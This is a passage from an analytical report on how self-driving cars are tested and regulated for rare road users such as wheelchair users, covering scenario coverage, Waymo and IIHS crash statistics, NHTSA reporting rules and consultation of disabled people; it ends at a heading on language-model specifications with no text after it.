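| Person on foot, 79.9% | Steady course, 90% | Marked crossing, 60% |
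| Cyclist, 15% | Stops partway, 5% | Road away from a crossing, 25% |
| Scooter rider, 3% | Speeds up suddenly, 3% | From behind a parked vehicle, 10% |
| Motorcyclist, 2% | Turns sharply, 1.9% | Road edge beside a blocked pavement, 4% |
| Wheelchair user, 0.1% | Travels backwards, 0.1% | Between lanes of slow traffic, 1% |

If the three columns are unrelated, multiplying the shares gives the expected number of recordings for each combination. That number is about 43,000 for a person on foot crossing steadily at a marked crossing, 54 for a wheelchair user doing the same, and 0.06 for a wheelchair user travelling backwards there. A developer would need about 1.7 million encounters to expect one example of the last combination.

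Of the 125 cells, 32 have an expected count below one. Wheelchair users account for 17 of these, scooter riders and motorcyclists for six each, cyclists for two and people on foot for one. Real recordings would differ because the columns are related. In California, for example, motorcyclists would fill many of the cells for riding between lanes. The wheelchair cells would probably remain the emptiest.

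The developer can set a minimum number of scenarios for every cell of the table before looking at the recordings. Twenty per cell would make 2,500 in total, less than a fifth of the number in Waymo's 2022 evaluation. Recordings can supply enough scenarios for the common cells. For the others, the developer could pay wheelchair users to show on a closed track how they start, stop and turn, then simulate the recorded paths in different settings. Wheelchair users would appear in 500 scenarios, enough to set a separate pass mark for them.

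Some cells may look absurd, but a developer should remove them only with a written reason, because they may describe ordinary behaviour. For example, a wheelchair user between lanes of slow traffic may be crossing the road, and a motorcyclist travelling backwards may be pushing the motorcycle out of a parking space.

Adding light and weather to the table, with five values each, brings it to 3,125 cells. A standard shortcut is to choose tests so that every pair of values from different columns occurs together at least once. For up to six columns of five values, 25 tests are enough, but then a wheelchair user would travel backwards in only one of the five settings. It seems better to test every combination of road user, movement and setting, and to use the shortcut only for light and weather.

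Even a full table contains only behaviour that someone thought to list. A developer who had never heard of anyone like Adam might leave out the row for "travels backwards", fill all 100 cells, and see no sign that a row was missing.

Developers can also use lists of behaviours that others have compiled. PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Archetypes* describes pedestrians who sprint through traffic or keep changing their minds, and its behaviours include crawling and having one's back turned. Software can also search for scenarios by using each failure to choose the next test. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that this is good at finding the unexpected, but it makes releases hard to compare because the tests differ for each one. A developer could run such a search alongside a fixed table.

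A simulator could even assign random speeds and directions to every kind of road user. Some wheelchairs would then travel backwards without anyone having to think of that case. But most of the random movements would be unrealistic, so someone would have to decide which failures to take seriously. An engineer who had never seen anyone travel like Adam might dismiss the backward wheelchair as a fault in the simulator.

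## What crash records show, and which groups they leave out

Once driverless cars are carrying passengers, crash records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Waymo publishes the fullest set. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its injury crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from human drivers, regardless of who was at fault:

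| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's summary gives no intervals for these three groups, so the table uses exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for small counts. These don't include the uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is larger.

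The reductions have been steady. After 56.7 million miles they were 92%, 82% and 82%, according to Waymo's *New Study*, and the peer-reviewed paper behind that announcement, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found all three statistically significant. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 93%, 84% and 84% by March 2026. The reduction for motorcyclists then fell by two percentage points in three months, but with only 43 crashes expected, a single crash changes the figure by more than two points.

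### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic data for the counties where it drives. It keeps passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaves out freeways, and divides the number of vehicles in injury crashes by the miles driven. It then makes two adjustments. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so it weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also allows for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, nobody reports to the police. In simplified form:

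expected crashes = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₖrₖ) / 0.68

Here m is Waymo's mileage in an area and r is the police-reported crash rate there.

The allowance for unreported crashes is uncertain, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may vary between cities. But even without the allowance, the reductions would be about 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists.

Waymo's cars also often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. This makes the company's overall injury rate look better, but it can't explain fewer injuries to people outside the car.

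### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

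The result varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The study included only one crash with a pedestrian, three with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about the risk to these groups. Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so its cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous.

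The two benchmarks also differ by a factor of about five. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach seems fairer to a taxi service that works mainly in busy districts, but it makes the estimated reduction in crashes depend on a model of where crashes happen.

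A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. At the human rates in the IIHS study, 271.3 million miles would produce about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists. Waymo had 7, 9 and 8. The reduction for pedestrians would still be clear, but chance could explain the reductions for cyclists and motorcyclists. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it ignores where the cars drive and compares all of Waymo's reported injuries, however minor, with human crashes that reached the police, but it suggests that the evidence is strongest for pedestrians.

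### What companies must report

Both analyses rely on crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply when an automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Deadline | Crashes that a company must report |
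|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with over $1,000 of likely damage, or with less damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

Earlier versions of the reporting rules covered any damage, however slight. Companies now have to report some kinds of minor crash but not others, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers. It expected the change to have no effect on its injury figures.

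NHTSA's order defines a vulnerable road user as anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, and explicitly includes people in wheelchairs. Someone on a four-wheeled mobility scooter should count too, because the order defines a motor vehicle as one made mainly for public roads. A company whose robotaxi hits a wheelchair user and causes any injury or damage must therefore report the crash within five days.

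But the order applies only to physical impacts. If a wheelchair user tips over while hurrying out of a robotaxi's way and no vehicle touches them, the company apparently does not have to report the fall.

Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted its crash counts for mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without that mileage, outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates for any group.

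### How a wheelchair user appears in the records

A company reporting a crash chooses what its car hit from a list. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the form used until June 2025, includes the options "Motorcycle", "Non-Motorist: Pedestrian", "Non-Motorist: Cyclist" and "Non-Motorist: Other", but nothing for a wheelchair or mobility scooter. One company could therefore record a wheelchair user as a pedestrian and another could choose "Other". Similarly, the options for how the other party was moving include passing and changing lanes, but not riding between lanes, as some motorcyclists do.

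NHTSA reduced the number of fields in its crash reports in 2025. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), it asked to keep collecting the reports for another three years. A yes-or-no field for mobility aids would add little work, since most crashes don't involve a pedestrian.

Without such a field, researchers have to search the written description of each crash for mentions of wheelchairs. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep that description confidential. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions they used were at least partly blacked out, some of them completely. They also concluded that reading descriptions one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

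Records of human drivers' crashes also leave out some groups. American drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), but that count excludes people in wheelchairs and on mobility scooters. Since 2007, NHTSA's database of fatal crashes has listed wheelchair users under "Persons on Personal Conveyance". An NHTSA survey about the model form for police crash reports groups them with skaters and people inside buildings under "Other Pedestrian". Police often don't record the wheelchair at all, according to CityLab's *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* (2015). Teoh and colleagues left riders of electric scooters and similar devices out of their comparison because these riders could not be identified from police data.

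Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that 2.07 per 100,000 wheelchair users in the United States died in road crashes each year between 2006 and 2012 (interval 1.60 to 2.54), according to CMAP's *Study examines the risk of road crash mortality for wheelchair users*. That was 36% higher than the pedestrian death rate for the whole population. In nearly half of the fatal crashes at intersections, the wheelchair user was in a crosswalk.

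This is a rate per person per year, so it doesn't account for how often wheelchair users go near traffic. If they crossed half as many roads as other people, their risk per crossing would be about 2.7 times as high. The estimate also covers only deaths, while Waymo's results for people outside the car cover injuries. Finding out whether Waymo is safer than human drivers for wheelchair users would require injury counts for both, which public records do not contain.

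### What a 93% reduction can hide

Suppose one in 1,000 of the pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers involves a wheelchair user. Human drivers would then be expected to have 0.093 such crashes over Waymo's entire mileage. The table shows what would happen if Waymo's cars reduced injury crashes by 93% for everyone else but treated wheelchair users differently.

| Risk to wheelchair users, compared with human drivers | Expected wheelchair crashes | Overall reduction for pedestrians | Chance of no wheelchair crash |
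|---|---|---|---|
| 93% lower | 0.007 | 93.0% | 99% |
| The same | 0.093 | 92.9% | 91% |
| Ten times as high | 0.93 | 92.0% | 39% |

Even if the cars were ten times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, the overall reduction would fall by only one percentage point. That change would be too small to notice, because the interval for pedestrians is 13 points wide. There would also be a 39% chance that no wheelchair user had been injured.

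Nothing in the data suggests that Waymo's cars are this dangerous to wheelchair users. The sensors and caution that protect other pedestrians probably protect most wheelchair users too, but the 93% figure is not evidence that they do.

More driving would add evidence only slowly. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week. Under the table's assumption, human drivers covering the same distance each week would be expected to injure one wheelchair user about every 14 years. Waymo's cars would have to go about 42 years without injuring one to show with 95% confidence that they were any safer than human drivers. A growing fleet would shorten this, but the software would change many times during that period.

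### The rule of three

The figure of 42 years comes from a general result called the rule of three. If the chance of a collision in each encounter is p, and encounters are independent, the chance of no collision in n encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a clean record. For small p the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean encounters, the risk could still be as high as 1%.

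Showing that a car hits fewer than one wheelchair user per million encounters therefore takes 3 million encounters if there are no collisions, or about 4.7 million if there is one. If one in 1,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, a fleet has to encounter 3 billion pedestrians to encounter 3 million wheelchair users. If one in 1,000 wheelchair users travels backwards, as Adam does, showing that the car stays below the same collision rate for that group takes encounters with 3 trillion pedestrians.

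Waymo's cars would already have passed three billion pedestrians if they had averaged 11 per mile, which is plausible in a city centre if everyone on the pavement counts. The company may already have recorded millions of encounters with wheelchair users. It would have to count these encounters to use them, and a count made by the car's own software would miss any wheelchair user the software failed to recognise.

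Most of those encounters would also be easy ones, with the person staying on the pavement, so a million of them would provide little evidence about what happens when someone rolls into the road. The rule also assumes that the records identify every collision. If they identify only half of the collisions with wheelchair users, finding none in the records supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Evidence other than crashes

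Less serious events are more common, so they can reveal a difference sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes this point about minor collisions and reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often such collisions happen.

Near misses are more common still. Suppose a developer counts every time a car comes within one second of hitting someone, and this happens once in 10,000 encounters. At that rate, 100,000 encounters with wheelchair users would produce about ten near misses, but probably no collisions. If there were 40 near misses, the developer would know that something was wrong. Estimating the risk of injury from near misses is harder, because the number of near misses per injury may differ for wheelchair users. A car that fails to detect them at all may have fewer near misses for each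 collision than one that detects them late.

Hard braking is easy to record but ambiguous. A car that often brakes hard near wheelchair users may be detecting them late or being overcautious, while one that never does may have slowed down in good time or not reacted to them at all. How closely and how fast the car passes them would be more informative, especially when compared with how it passes people on foot at the same crossings.

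Complaints can reveal problems that don't appear in crash data, such as a car that keeps edging towards a wheelchair user on a crossing. Anyone can report a safety problem with an automated vehicle to NHTSA. If a complaint alleges that a car hit someone and caused injury or damage, the company must report the crash even before it has verified the claim. A complaint with a time and place also helps the developer find the recording. However, complaints can't show how often a problem occurs, and people who have stopped crossing a dangerous road have no new incidents there to report.

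Targeted trials are the most direct way to deal with rarity, because the developer chooses whom the car meets. If 300 staged encounters with people travelling backwards in wheelchairs produce no failures, the failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. Cars would have to meet about 300 million pedestrians to collect 300 such encounters by chance. A 1% limit is far weaker than one in a million, but it would rule out the failure Treviranus described, in which every model chose to drive on. Developers would have to repeat the trials after major software changes, and the results would apply only to the speeds and street layouts tested.

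### A pass mark for each group

Regulators could require a driving system to reduce injuries overall, or to meet a separate standard for each group. The main argument for separate standards is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A wheelchair user injured by a robotaxi gains nothing from the crashes it avoided with other people. An overall standard also gives a developer little reason to find out how safely its cars drive around wheelchair users, because the group is too small to have much effect on whether the system meets the standard.

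For larger groups, separate standards are already practical. Waymo had significant results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists after 56.7 million miles.

Crash data are too noisy to show whether a system is safe for small groups. If a regulator tested 20 groups separately, and each test had a 5% chance of failing a safe system, the system would have a 64% chance of failing at least one. Requiring stronger evidence before failing a system would reduce these false alarms, but the tests would then almost never detect a real problem affecting a small group. Similarly, Waymo says it pools its results across software versions because dividing the miles reduces the statistical power of the analysis.

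A more serious objection is that delay can cause harm. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which deploying a system slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for a much better one. In June 2026 Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about 13 injury crashes a week. At that rate, if a regulator stopped the fleet for six months and human drivers covered the same miles, there would be about 340 more injury crashes. If the regulator did this because the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers to wheelchair users, the pause would prevent about 0.3 injury crashes involving wheelchair users, on the earlier assumptions.

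That is a strong argument against stopping a whole fleet because of a poor result for one small group, but a much weaker one against having a pass mark. A developer that failed could instead have to slow its cars near wheelchair users, avoid certain streets at busy times, and fix the problem by a deadline. Waymo's safety gains for everyone else would largely continue in the meantime.

Crash records are probably the best way to judge how safe self-driving cars are for large groups, and targeted trials the best way for small ones. A single failure in a trial should lead to a larger trial before any penalty, because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 staged encounters would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. But if a car drove at the wheelchair user in most runs, no further statistics would be needed. The developer would know whom its cars endanger, and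 the regulator would have to decide whether they could keep driving where they might meet such a person.

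## Who is consulted when requirements are set

A developer is unlikely to stage hundreds of encounters with wheelchair users unless its own requirements or a regulator's rules call for it. People outside the company can try to change those requirements by advising the developer, joining a standards committee, answering a government consultation, opposing a permit or going to court.

Much of what companies and governments ask disabled people about self-driving cars is about riding in them. A wheelchair user may be unable to board a robotaxi because it has no ramp, and may also be in danger when crossing the road in front of it. The first problem requires a ramp and the second requires better detection, so a company can consult disabled people about boarding for years without asking how they cross a road.

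### Advisers and committee members

Developers can choose when to ask disabled people for advice and whether to follow it. For *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!*, Heuser (2024) interviewed eight representatives of disability organisations about robotaxis in California. Waymo and Cruise were both working with disabled people, but interviewees wanted a larger part in design, testing and regulation. They disagreed about whether the state should make accessibility compulsory. Those who opposed this trusted the companies to act voluntarily, and many had enjoyed working with them.

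Their trust may be well founded, since they had seen some of the work firsthand. But a company chooses its advisers and can stop inviting its critics, so the goodwill of the people it consulted is weak evidence of how its cars behave around everyone else.

Treviranus's warning about a wheelchair user who rolls backwards is the best-known case of an outsider advising developers about people outside the car. By Treviranus's account, the developers added training data, but the models repeated the mistake in the retest. The developers apparently did not change the requirements. If they had written down that a car must wait for a wheelchair user rolling backwards into its path, they would have had to treat the retest as a failure and fix the mistake. There appears to be no published case of a disability panel changing a developer's requirement for people outside the vehicle.

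Members of a standards committee have more power, because they draft the text and vote on it. The work can take years, which makes it hard for a small charity to take part. Treviranus chaired the committee behind Canada's standard on accessible AI, but that standard is voluntary and isn't specific to driving. It is unclear who asked for the new types of road user in the amendment to IEEE 2846. There is no documented case of disabled people bringing about a change to a driving standard.

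The committee that matters most to carmakers in Europe is a United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations. Governments vote there, while industry and road-user associations can take part without a vote. The forum has developed a regulation on automated driving. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document from June, Britain's Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if governments adopted it. The regulation requires a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a safety case and a way to monitor their vehicles in service.

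Industry respondents in Britain have repeatedly asked the government not to add to the UN requirements. Common rules lower costs and let a manufacturer sell the same car in many countries, but they also make it harder for a group that was absent from the UN talks to win extra protection at home.

### Britain's safety principles

Britain has published an unusually full record of who takes part in writing its requirements for self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of the principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect. While preparing it, the secretary must consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety. The list doesn't name disabled people, although a disability organisation could count as representing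 road users.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version of the statement. Revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a group that wants stronger wording has its best chance of a parliamentary debate when the first version is considered. The government consulted on a draft until 9 September 2026 and planned to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

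The sixth of the draft's ten principles is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, seek to minimise risk to other road users and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that they should be considerate around people at greater risk, including motorcyclists, children and disabled people.

This is more than most countries offer, but the draft doesn't define "group". If regulators count all pedestrians as one group, a car could meet the sixth principle while endangering wheelchair users, whose injuries would barely affect the total. The Department for Transport also decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. That problem is much worse for small groups, so most of the evidence would have to come from staged trials before authorisation,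 which the draft doesn't require.

Under the tenth principle, on representative data, any recordings of human drivers that a developer uses should come from comparable locations and circumstances and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The principle doesn't cover whom those drivers encountered, so a developer could arguably satisfy it with thousands of hours of good driving in which nobody met a wheelchair user.

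Before writing the draft, the government ran a call for evidence in the summer of 2025. The Department for Transport (2026) reports 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. Some of the 15 individuals who responded may have been disabled.

Other respondents raised the issue anyway. Several doubted that a self-driving car could properly identify people with wheelchairs, mobility aids or guide dogs, or people who move differently. Some pointed out that developers do not test vehicles on dummies with diverse appearance or behaviour. The government heard about the problem, but the summary contains nothing as specific as how fast a powered wheelchair moves or how its user gets round a parked van. A disability organisation could have collected such details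 from its members.

Of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Some opponents thought the UN regulation already covered fairness, and others thought fairness had nothing to do with road safety. The protections in the draft match the majority's view, but the department had proposed a fairness principle before the consultation, so it is unclear whether the consultation changed the requirement.

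Disability groups also seem to have been absent from some later discussions. PACTS, a British transport safety body, held a meeting on the draft in July 2026 and listed participants from government, universities, industry, insurers, local authorities and road safety organisations. The transport technology association ITS UK (2026) supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its September *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*. Disability organisations may have sent their own responses before the consultation closed.

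### Permits for passenger services

Britain's separate rules for services that carry passengers have been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Before granting a permit, the government must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the permit would substantially affect. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must also consider whether the permit would help people learn how to design such services for older or disabled passengers. This duty does not cover older or disabled people crossing in front of the vehicle.

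The consultation on the detailed permit rules drew 169 responses, half of them from individuals, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). As a result, the department made one change to the regulations, which lets it share more information with emergency responders about how to deal with the vehicles. Responses from seven emergency services may have contributed to this change.

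Disabled people's concerns instead went into guidance that has no legal force. The government also set up an accessibility panel, which a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament describes as a non-statutory advisory body. The panel's work centres on passenger services. It could also take up the question, raised by some respondents, of whether AI can recognise mobility aids, but it cannot make a developer answer.

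One local authority made the more practical suggestion that permit holders publish which disability groups they had consulted, what those groups told them and how this changed their vehicles and procedures. This would cost little and show whether the advice had any effect. If the reports also covered people outside the vehicle, readers could check whether anyone had asked how wheelchair users cross the road.

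Local authorities can block a service but have little control over safety testing. In London, the national vehicle standards agency grants and withdraws permits, but Transport for London (TfL) must consent, according to the London Assembly. The government believes a consenting authority should judge how a service fits into local transport and need not repeat national safety tests. A wheelchair user can therefore lobby TfL about ramps and pick-up points, but has to go to central government about how well vehicles detect wheelchairs.

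London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends that the government give the licensing power to TfL. The committee can investigate and recommend but does not grant permits. It heard evidence of hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres, and it doubts whether safety results from American cities will apply to London's streets. It also found that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible. London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) reports that in August 2026 TfL approved up to 15 of these vehicles for a year, with supervision. TfL had still not published its guidance on consent by October, so campaigners could still influence what it asks of operators.

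### Challenging a permit or going to court

*Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Nevada gave Waymo a permit in August 2026 to deploy 1,000 driverless vehicles around Las Vegas. A few days later, Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, filed an emergency petition to stop the permit. State law requires companies to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles on request, which they usually do by hiring human-driven taxis. Waymo had not yet arranged any accessible vehicles.

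The Nevada Transportation Authority told Fitzgerald that it didn't have to respond to petitions filed after a decision. Fitzgerald points out that state law allows such petitions within 15 days, and Brickl had met that deadline. Waymo said it would comply with the accessibility requirements. As of Fitzgerald's September report, the petition had not changed the permit.

Brickl could cite a Nevada law on access for passengers. Someone worried that a car might not detect a wheelchair would have found it much harder to name a requirement that the company had broken. Lawsuits face the same difficulty, because courts mostly enforce existing duties or award damages after an injury. A lawsuit over a detection failure may therefore have to wait until a car has hit someone, and even then it may not lead to any public change. Oscar Nilsson's lawsuit over his collision with a Cruise car ended in a secret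 settlement, with no announced change to how the cars return from an abandoned lane change. No lawsuit appears to have produced a new requirement for how a driving system treats disabled people outside the vehicle.

Regulators can act faster when they control the permit. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. But that decision also followed an injury. In August 2023, the state's utilities commission had let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid services in San Francisco, a change that some disabled people had opposed and others had supported.

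### What the law requires in late 2026

The table compares the main rules on the safety of people outside the vehicle with the opportunities for outsiders to comment.

| Rules | Vulnerable or disabled people outside the vehicle | Who has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, draft safety principles | Better road safety for all; no disproportionate increase in risk to any group; consideration for disabled people | Organisations for businesses, road users and road safety; Parliament |
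| UN regulation, expected in 2027 | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful driver | Governments vote; associations attend |
| European Union, 2022 approval rules | Collision tests with pedestrians; no weighing of people by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable | Member states vote; the public can comment on drafts |
| United States, federal | Companies report crashes, including those with wheelchair users; no federal approval of driving systems before release | The public can comment on proposed rules |
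| California | Developers certify that they have tested their vehicles and consider them safe | The public can comment on proposed rules and passenger permits |

None of these rules specifically requires the authorities to consult disabled people about safety outside the vehicle. Governments that have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities have a more general duty to consult disabled people closely, through their organisations, on decisions that concern them. Britain and the European Union have ratified it, but the United States has not. How a car detects a wheelchair surely concerns wheelchair users, so a call for evidence in which no disability groups took part hardly seems enough, even though it was open to them.

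In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended stronger protection for vulnerable road users. It argued that automated vehicles may have to behave differently around these people to give them equal protection. The group said vehicles should adapt to vulnerable people, who should not have to adapt to new dangers. The recommendation is not binding.

Britain's draft also aims to make roads safer for everyone, but it doesn't require developers to try to narrow existing gaps between groups. Its clause on groups covers only increases in risk. Suppose wheelchair users face ten times the risk of other pedestrians at each crossing, and self-driving cars halve the risk for everyone. The cars satisfy that clause because nobody's risk has increased, but wheelchair users still face ten times the risk of other pedestrians. Under the expert group's recommendation, developers would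 also have to try to narrow the gap, for example by making cars slow down earlier when a wheelchair user is near the road.

### Demands before release

In the brief for the American disability rights organisation DREDF, Moura argues that disabled people should take part in development from the start, because the decisions that cause bias tend to come early. Moura says developers should include people without professional credentials and treat experience of disability as expertise. Outside experts and disabled people should audit the algorithms together, and audits of the training data should be public. Moura also wants crash tests with dummies that represent disabled people, and scenarios in which someone has to use the road because a pavement is damaged or covered in snow.

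Under these proposals, the burden of proving that an algorithm is biased must not fall on those it harms. Wheelchair users who had to prove from crash records that a car was dangerous might wait decades for enough crashes, and some of them would be among the victims. A developer that had to prove the car was safe could begin with 300 staged encounters, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

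Moura also wants the algorithms to be public where possible. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse, and the brief acknowledges that even engineers struggle to interpret the neural networks used for detection. A wheelchair user would learn more from a staged trial in front of independent witnesses than from published algorithms, and the company would reveal less of its software.

Campaigners whom Giles interviewed about the London trials in August 2026 raised concerns about disabled people's safety outside the cars and their access as passengers. Joseph Wilk complained that the cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles, and he wanted the government to make accessibility compulsory. He said that driverless cars would matter less if London had truly accessible public transport. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, worried that passengers would lose drivers'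 help with finding the taxi, carrying luggage or using a ramp.

Developers answer that their cars already hurt fewer people than human drivers do, and that every delay leaves more driving to humans. The British government largely accepts this. It cites Waymo's reductions in injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and expects that requiring cars to drive better than a careful and competent driver would delay the benefits. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one against a few weeks of trials with disabled people, which developers could run alongside their other tests.

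Companies also point to the benefit for blind and partially sighted passengers, who cannot drive and may value travelling alone. Gaunt agrees. Some human drivers unlawfully refuse to carry guide dogs, and Gaunt called the prospect of removing that risk "exciting".

### The "disability diversion"

Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, thinks the industry uses such benefits to deflect criticism. Williams, who also questioned how self-driving cars would recognise wheelchairs on the road, told Giles that when people criticise a system like this, its supporters reply that it will save disabled people, a response Williams calls the "disability diversion". Williams thinks driverless taxis do improve access in some ways, but largely because cities have failed to make public transport accessible.

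The charge is fair when the reply doesn't address the criticism. For example, a developer asked about detecting wheelchairs might describe a blind passenger's first trip alone. The story may be true and important, but it contains no information about detection. The switch is easy to miss because the word "disabled" covers both the person who gains and the person at risk, even when they belong to different groups. In London, a blind passenger could ride in the trial vehicles, but someone who couldn't leave their wheelchair could not.

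But the benefits can be real even when a company uses them this way. Williams accepts that some disabled people would need taxis for the first or last part of a journey even with better public transport, and has seen human drivers turn wheelchair users away. A blind person who says they want driverless taxis is not necessarily being used as a diversion. Regulators could guard against such diversion by requiring separate evidence on each issue, so that a good record with blind passengers does not count as evidence of safety around wheelchair users.

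### Why one representative is not enough

Research on pavements suggests that a regulator who adds one disabled person to each committee could still miss problems faced by people who use other mobility aids. In *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025), Li, Eisenberg and colleagues showed 52 photographs of pavements, most with obstacles, damaged surfaces or missing kerb ramps, to people who used canes, walkers, mobility scooters, or manual or motorised wheelchairs. Respondents judged whether they could get past with their own aid. Cane users were more likely to say yes, and scooter users were more likely to see a problem.

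*Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of people who use the same mobility aid, with data from 135 people, some of whom used more than one. The study covered 52 photographs and five aids. At least 80% of people gave the same answer in only 36 of the 260 combinations of photograph and aid (14%). For features such as narrow pavements and damaged surfaces, 30% to 60% of people leaned the opposite way from their own group. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each person judged only about 50 photographs, and people may judge a photograph differently from a real street.

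These answers matter for driving because someone who cannot get past an obstacle may go into the road. Software that assumes wheelchair users can pass a certain kind of obstacle will not predict this movement by those who can't. Maia and colleagues could predict a new person's answers somewhat better after asking that person about eight photographs. A car cannot question a stranger on the pavement, so its software has to allow for the person either passing the obstacle or going into the road.

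In the other 224 combinations, more than one person in five disagreed with the most common answer or gave no clear one. If exactly one in five holds a different view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of n people includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

That is 20% for a single representative, 67% for five people and 96% for 14. The panel's procedure also matters. If 14 people vote on whether wheelchair users can pass an obstacle, the majority's answer becomes the requirement and the other answers are lost, much as they are when a model is trained on average error. Moura makes a similar objection to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which more than two million people chose whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. A majority can overlook a minority's needs however many people take part. For a safety requirement, a panel should record the whole range of answers, including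 the highest speed and the sharpest turn that any member describes.

Even a large panel would probably not include anyone like Adam. If one wheelchair user in 1,000 travels backwards, a panel of 14 wheelchair users chosen at random has about a 1.4% chance of including such a person, and a 95% chance would require about 3,000 people. It would be much quicker to ask the panel members and their organisations whether they know anyone who moves in a way that nobody on the panel does. Treviranus knew to test for a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because a friend did so.

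## The same problem in written specifications for language models

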